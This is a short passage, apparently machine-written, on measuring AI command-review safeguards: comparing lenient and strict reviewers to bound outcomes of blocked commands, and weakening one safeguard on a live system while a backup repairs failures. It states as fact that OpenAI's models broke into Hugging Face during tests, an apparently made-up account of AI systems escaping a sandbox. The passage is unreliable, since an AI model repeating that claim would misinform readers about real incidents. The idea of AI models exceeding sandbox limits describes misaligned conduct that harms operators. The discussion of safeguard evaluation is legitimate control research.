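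A company's reviewers often already differ in strictness, so a lenient one allows some commands that a strict one would block. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* describes how Lakkaraju and colleagues used such differences between decision-makers in 2017 to bound the possible outcomes of rejected cases. The method works only if the reviewers see similar commands, and it doesn't cover commands that all of them block.

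For those, a sandbox is the safer choice, though tests can exceed their limits, as OpenAI's did when its models broke into Hugging Face. A company that must experiment on a live system can weaken one safeguard while keeping another. Suppose the reviewer skips 100 risky commands, and ten are expected to fail. If a backup repairs 95% of failures, the expected number of lasting losses falls from ten to one half. The repair log still records every failure, so the company can estimate the damage they would have done without the backup.
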